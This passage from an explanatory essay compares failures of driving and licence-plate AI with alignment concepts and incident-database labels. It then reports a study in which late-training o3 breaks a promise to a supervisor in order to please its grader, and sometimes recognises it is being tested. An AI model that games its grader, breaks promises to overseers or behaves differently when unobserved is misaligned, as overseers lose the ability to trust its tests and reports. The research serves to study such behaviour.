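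A fall in complaints also doesn't show that the cars became better at recognizing obstacles, because the number of complaints is itself a proxy for safety. Tesla could have achieved the same fall by raising the threshold for braking, which would have made the cars miss more real hazards. Drivers complain about needless braking, but few would notice that their car had become slower to react to a danger they had already seen.

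The institutional view explains something different, how quickly Tesla responded. NHTSA opened its investigation in the same month as the first update, which suggests that public complaints may have led Tesla to act sooner. The view explains less about why the cars braked.

The Ford driver monitor's failure is harder to explain as only a reliability fault. The monitor measured the direction of the driver's gaze accurately but treated looking at a phone above the steering wheel as looking at the road. Engineers could improve it only by changing what it measured or what its camera could see.

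Amodei and colleagues' category of a wrong objective therefore fits better. Shah and colleagues use a related term, *outer misalignment*, for a gap between what designers want and what they actually specify. But they would not call the monitor a case of goal misgeneralization, because their definition requires that the system be capable of the intended task, and the Ford's camera couldn't see the phone. Whether the failure counts as one of alignment depends on the definition:

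| Definition | Misread plate | Monitor that counted a phone as the road |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, in Amodei and colleagues' sense | Yes | Yes |
| Outer misalignment, as Shah and colleagues use the term | No, the designers specified the right text | Yes, they specified gaze direction but wanted attention |
| Goal misgeneralization, in Shah and colleagues' sense | No, the reader simply fails | No, the camera can't see the phone |
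| Failure to *try* to do what the operator wants, in Christiano's sense | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

Ford could sell the monitor because the United States has no performance standard for such systems. A regulator could have required a better monitor without taking a position on what alignment means.

### How do incident databases label these cases?

The AI Incident Database collects news articles, lawsuits and other reports of harm involving AI. It has entries for Denise Green, Brian Hofer and the Gilliam family in Aurora. Its *Incident 246* concerns a 2014 stop in a Kansas City suburb. A camera read a 7 as a 2, and police looking for an Oldsmobile stopped a BMW.

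The database applies several sets of categories, including one from researchers at MIT that puts 253 incidents under "lack of capability or robustness" and 115 under unfair discrimination. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* puts the overwhelming majority of incidents in its domain of system failures and limitations into the same category. Someone who believes these failures are reliability faults could cite the numbers as proof.

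These failures prove very little about AI alignment, because a language model labeled them by reading the reports. The AI Incident Database describes this labeling as a proof of concept. A news article about a wrongful stop rarely contains the evidence needed to tell whether the system had the wrong objective or misread a blurred image, so even a careful human reader could only guess.

The Aurora entry, for example, is labeled "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", which may fairly describe how police treated a Black family. But the label doesn't explain why the software matched a car to a motorcycle from another state, and anyone who searched only the robustness category would miss the case.

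The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor, for which a language model writes the explanations. The OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* classifies the end of the investigation as an "AI incident" and files it under robustness, although it reports no crashes or injuries. The OECD's *Flock AI License Plate Readers Misused by Police, Prompting Privacy Reforms* (2026) groups a wrongful stop with officers' use of the cameras for stalking, but these harms need quite different remedies.

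Trends in the labels are no more reliable. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation grew. Robustness failures could have become more common and still made up a smaller share if scams increased faster, so the decline doesn't show that cameras and cars improved.

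The databases are useful for finding cases. But a classifier given a short article about a misread plate will probably label it "robustness" whichever view of alignment is correct, so the label is not evidence for any of those views.

### What carries over to more capable models?

The NTSB thinks the driver in the Philadelphia crash probably got around the gaze monitor supervising her by holding her phone where the monitor would record her as looking at the road.

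*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence in OpenAI's o3 model of whether training can produce a language model that treats its own overseers this way. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score from an automated *grader*. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so any good behavior has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart.

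The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, therefore created a situation in which the two models would act differently. They trained two copies of the same version of o3 on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set implied the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

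| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents always gave the leadership the opposite preference to the grader's, so a model that followed its developers would have moved the other way. The late version followed the grader much more strongly than the earlier one did, and often made this choice explicit in its written reasoning.

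This experiment has limits. Højmark and colleagues used versions of o3 from a training run without safety training, so the finished product might behave differently. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about honesty produced most of the change. Grader-following also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, but the strength of the trend varied.

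Still, the researchers ruled out the possibility that the later versions had simply become more willing to follow anyone the documents described. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the model's behavior changed comparatively little over training.

A plate reader makes the same errors whether or not anyone is checking. If it reads a dirty 3 as an 8 on the road, it will do the same with that picture in an audit. So Roseville's count of false alerts is evidence about alerts that nobody audited, provided conditions are similar. Tests of a grader-pleasing model don't support the same inference, because the model may behave well only where it expects a grader. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly, they found examples of models that recognized the experiment as a test, which is one reason they used documents.

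The usual fix, adding more varied training examples, may not carry over either. In a simple video game called CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the right end of each level because the coin was always there. When researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it. Shah and colleagues fixed this by varying the coin's position in training, even when it varied only within the last fifth of the level. Engineers improve cameras and braking software in much the same way, by adding pictures of worn plates or unusual shadows.

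Varied training works on CoinRun because running right no longer earns a reward when the coin is somewhere else. But every training task has a grader, however varied the tasks are. A model that correctly infers what each grader rewards will keep scoring well, so the training does not push it to change. The steep fall in complaints about Tesla is therefore a poor basis for optimism about this problem.

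The lessons about people transfer more easily. The radiologists and doctors who followed wrong advice from AI made much the same mistake as officers who believed an alert, and the doctors got theirs from a language model. A company that relies on employees to approve an AI agent's actions should expect some employees to stop looking closely, especially if the agent is nearly always right. The company can measure this by planting errors, as airports do with baggage screeners. To find out whether the agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is reviewing its work, the company would need an experiment more like the one on o3.
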